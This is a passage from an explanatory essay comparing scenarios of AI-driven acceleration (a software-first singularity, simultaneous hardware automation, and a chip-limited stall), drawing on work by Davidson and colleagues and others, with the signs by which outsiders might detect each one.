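| Chips and factories | Little unusual | A boom in machinery, power plants and robots | Continued growth and long order books |
| Best place to look | Internal data at AI companies | Public economic statistics | Both |
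| Warning before very fast progress | Months or less | Years | Probably years |

In the software-first sequence, AI greatly improves its own software before it changes much in the physical world. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides, opens with a quotation expressing this idea, in which automated AI research is "enough" because the automated engineers would then solve the remaining problems in automating everything else. In a version that Davidson and colleagues consider fairly plausible, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months. AI then shortens the delays in making chips and building factories, so the hardware loops start quickly, before software progress has noticeably slowed.

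Outsiders might see very little of a software-only singularity until late. The clearest signs would be shorter gaps between AI generations, faster software progress per chip, and a shift of compute from customers to research. AI companies can keep all of these private. Power would concentrate among the owners of existing chips and algorithms, possibly in one company.

This sequence doesn't require a software-only singularity. A burst of software progress that soon faded could be enough if it produced AI capable of controlling robots and redesigning factories. But the first new factories would still have to be built with the machines and workers available at the time.

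If all the loops start at about the same time, progress speeds up much more gradually at first. Davidson and colleagues describe a version in which software and chip design together are too weak to sustain an acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because factories take a long time to build. Doubling times eventually fall to months or less because there is a lot of room to expand. They estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

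Automating the hardware chain would be hard to miss. Erdil and Barnett expect waves of automation to displace many workers and change public opinion well before growth becomes explosive. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories during the boom. Robot production would go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. Governments would have time to respond, and more of them would have some influence, since no country controls the whole chain.

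In the remaining sequence, automated research brings a burst of software progress and then runs short of chips. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before it slows. People still run the chip factories, and AI progress depends mainly on how many chips those factories deliver. Inside an AI company, agents would be waiting for experiments, and each extra agent would add less. Outsiders would see benchmark scores return to roughly their old trend while demand for chips stayed high.

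A stall would give the most time to prepare, but people could easily mistake it for the end of the acceleration. AI companies would have a large surplus of research labour and a strong reason to use it on whatever was holding them back. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to turn first to chip designs that existing factories can make, and to look for ways to build factories faster. So the stall could end well before human-run production had caught up. The earliest sign of this would probably be a shorter time between designing a chip and installing it in large numbers.
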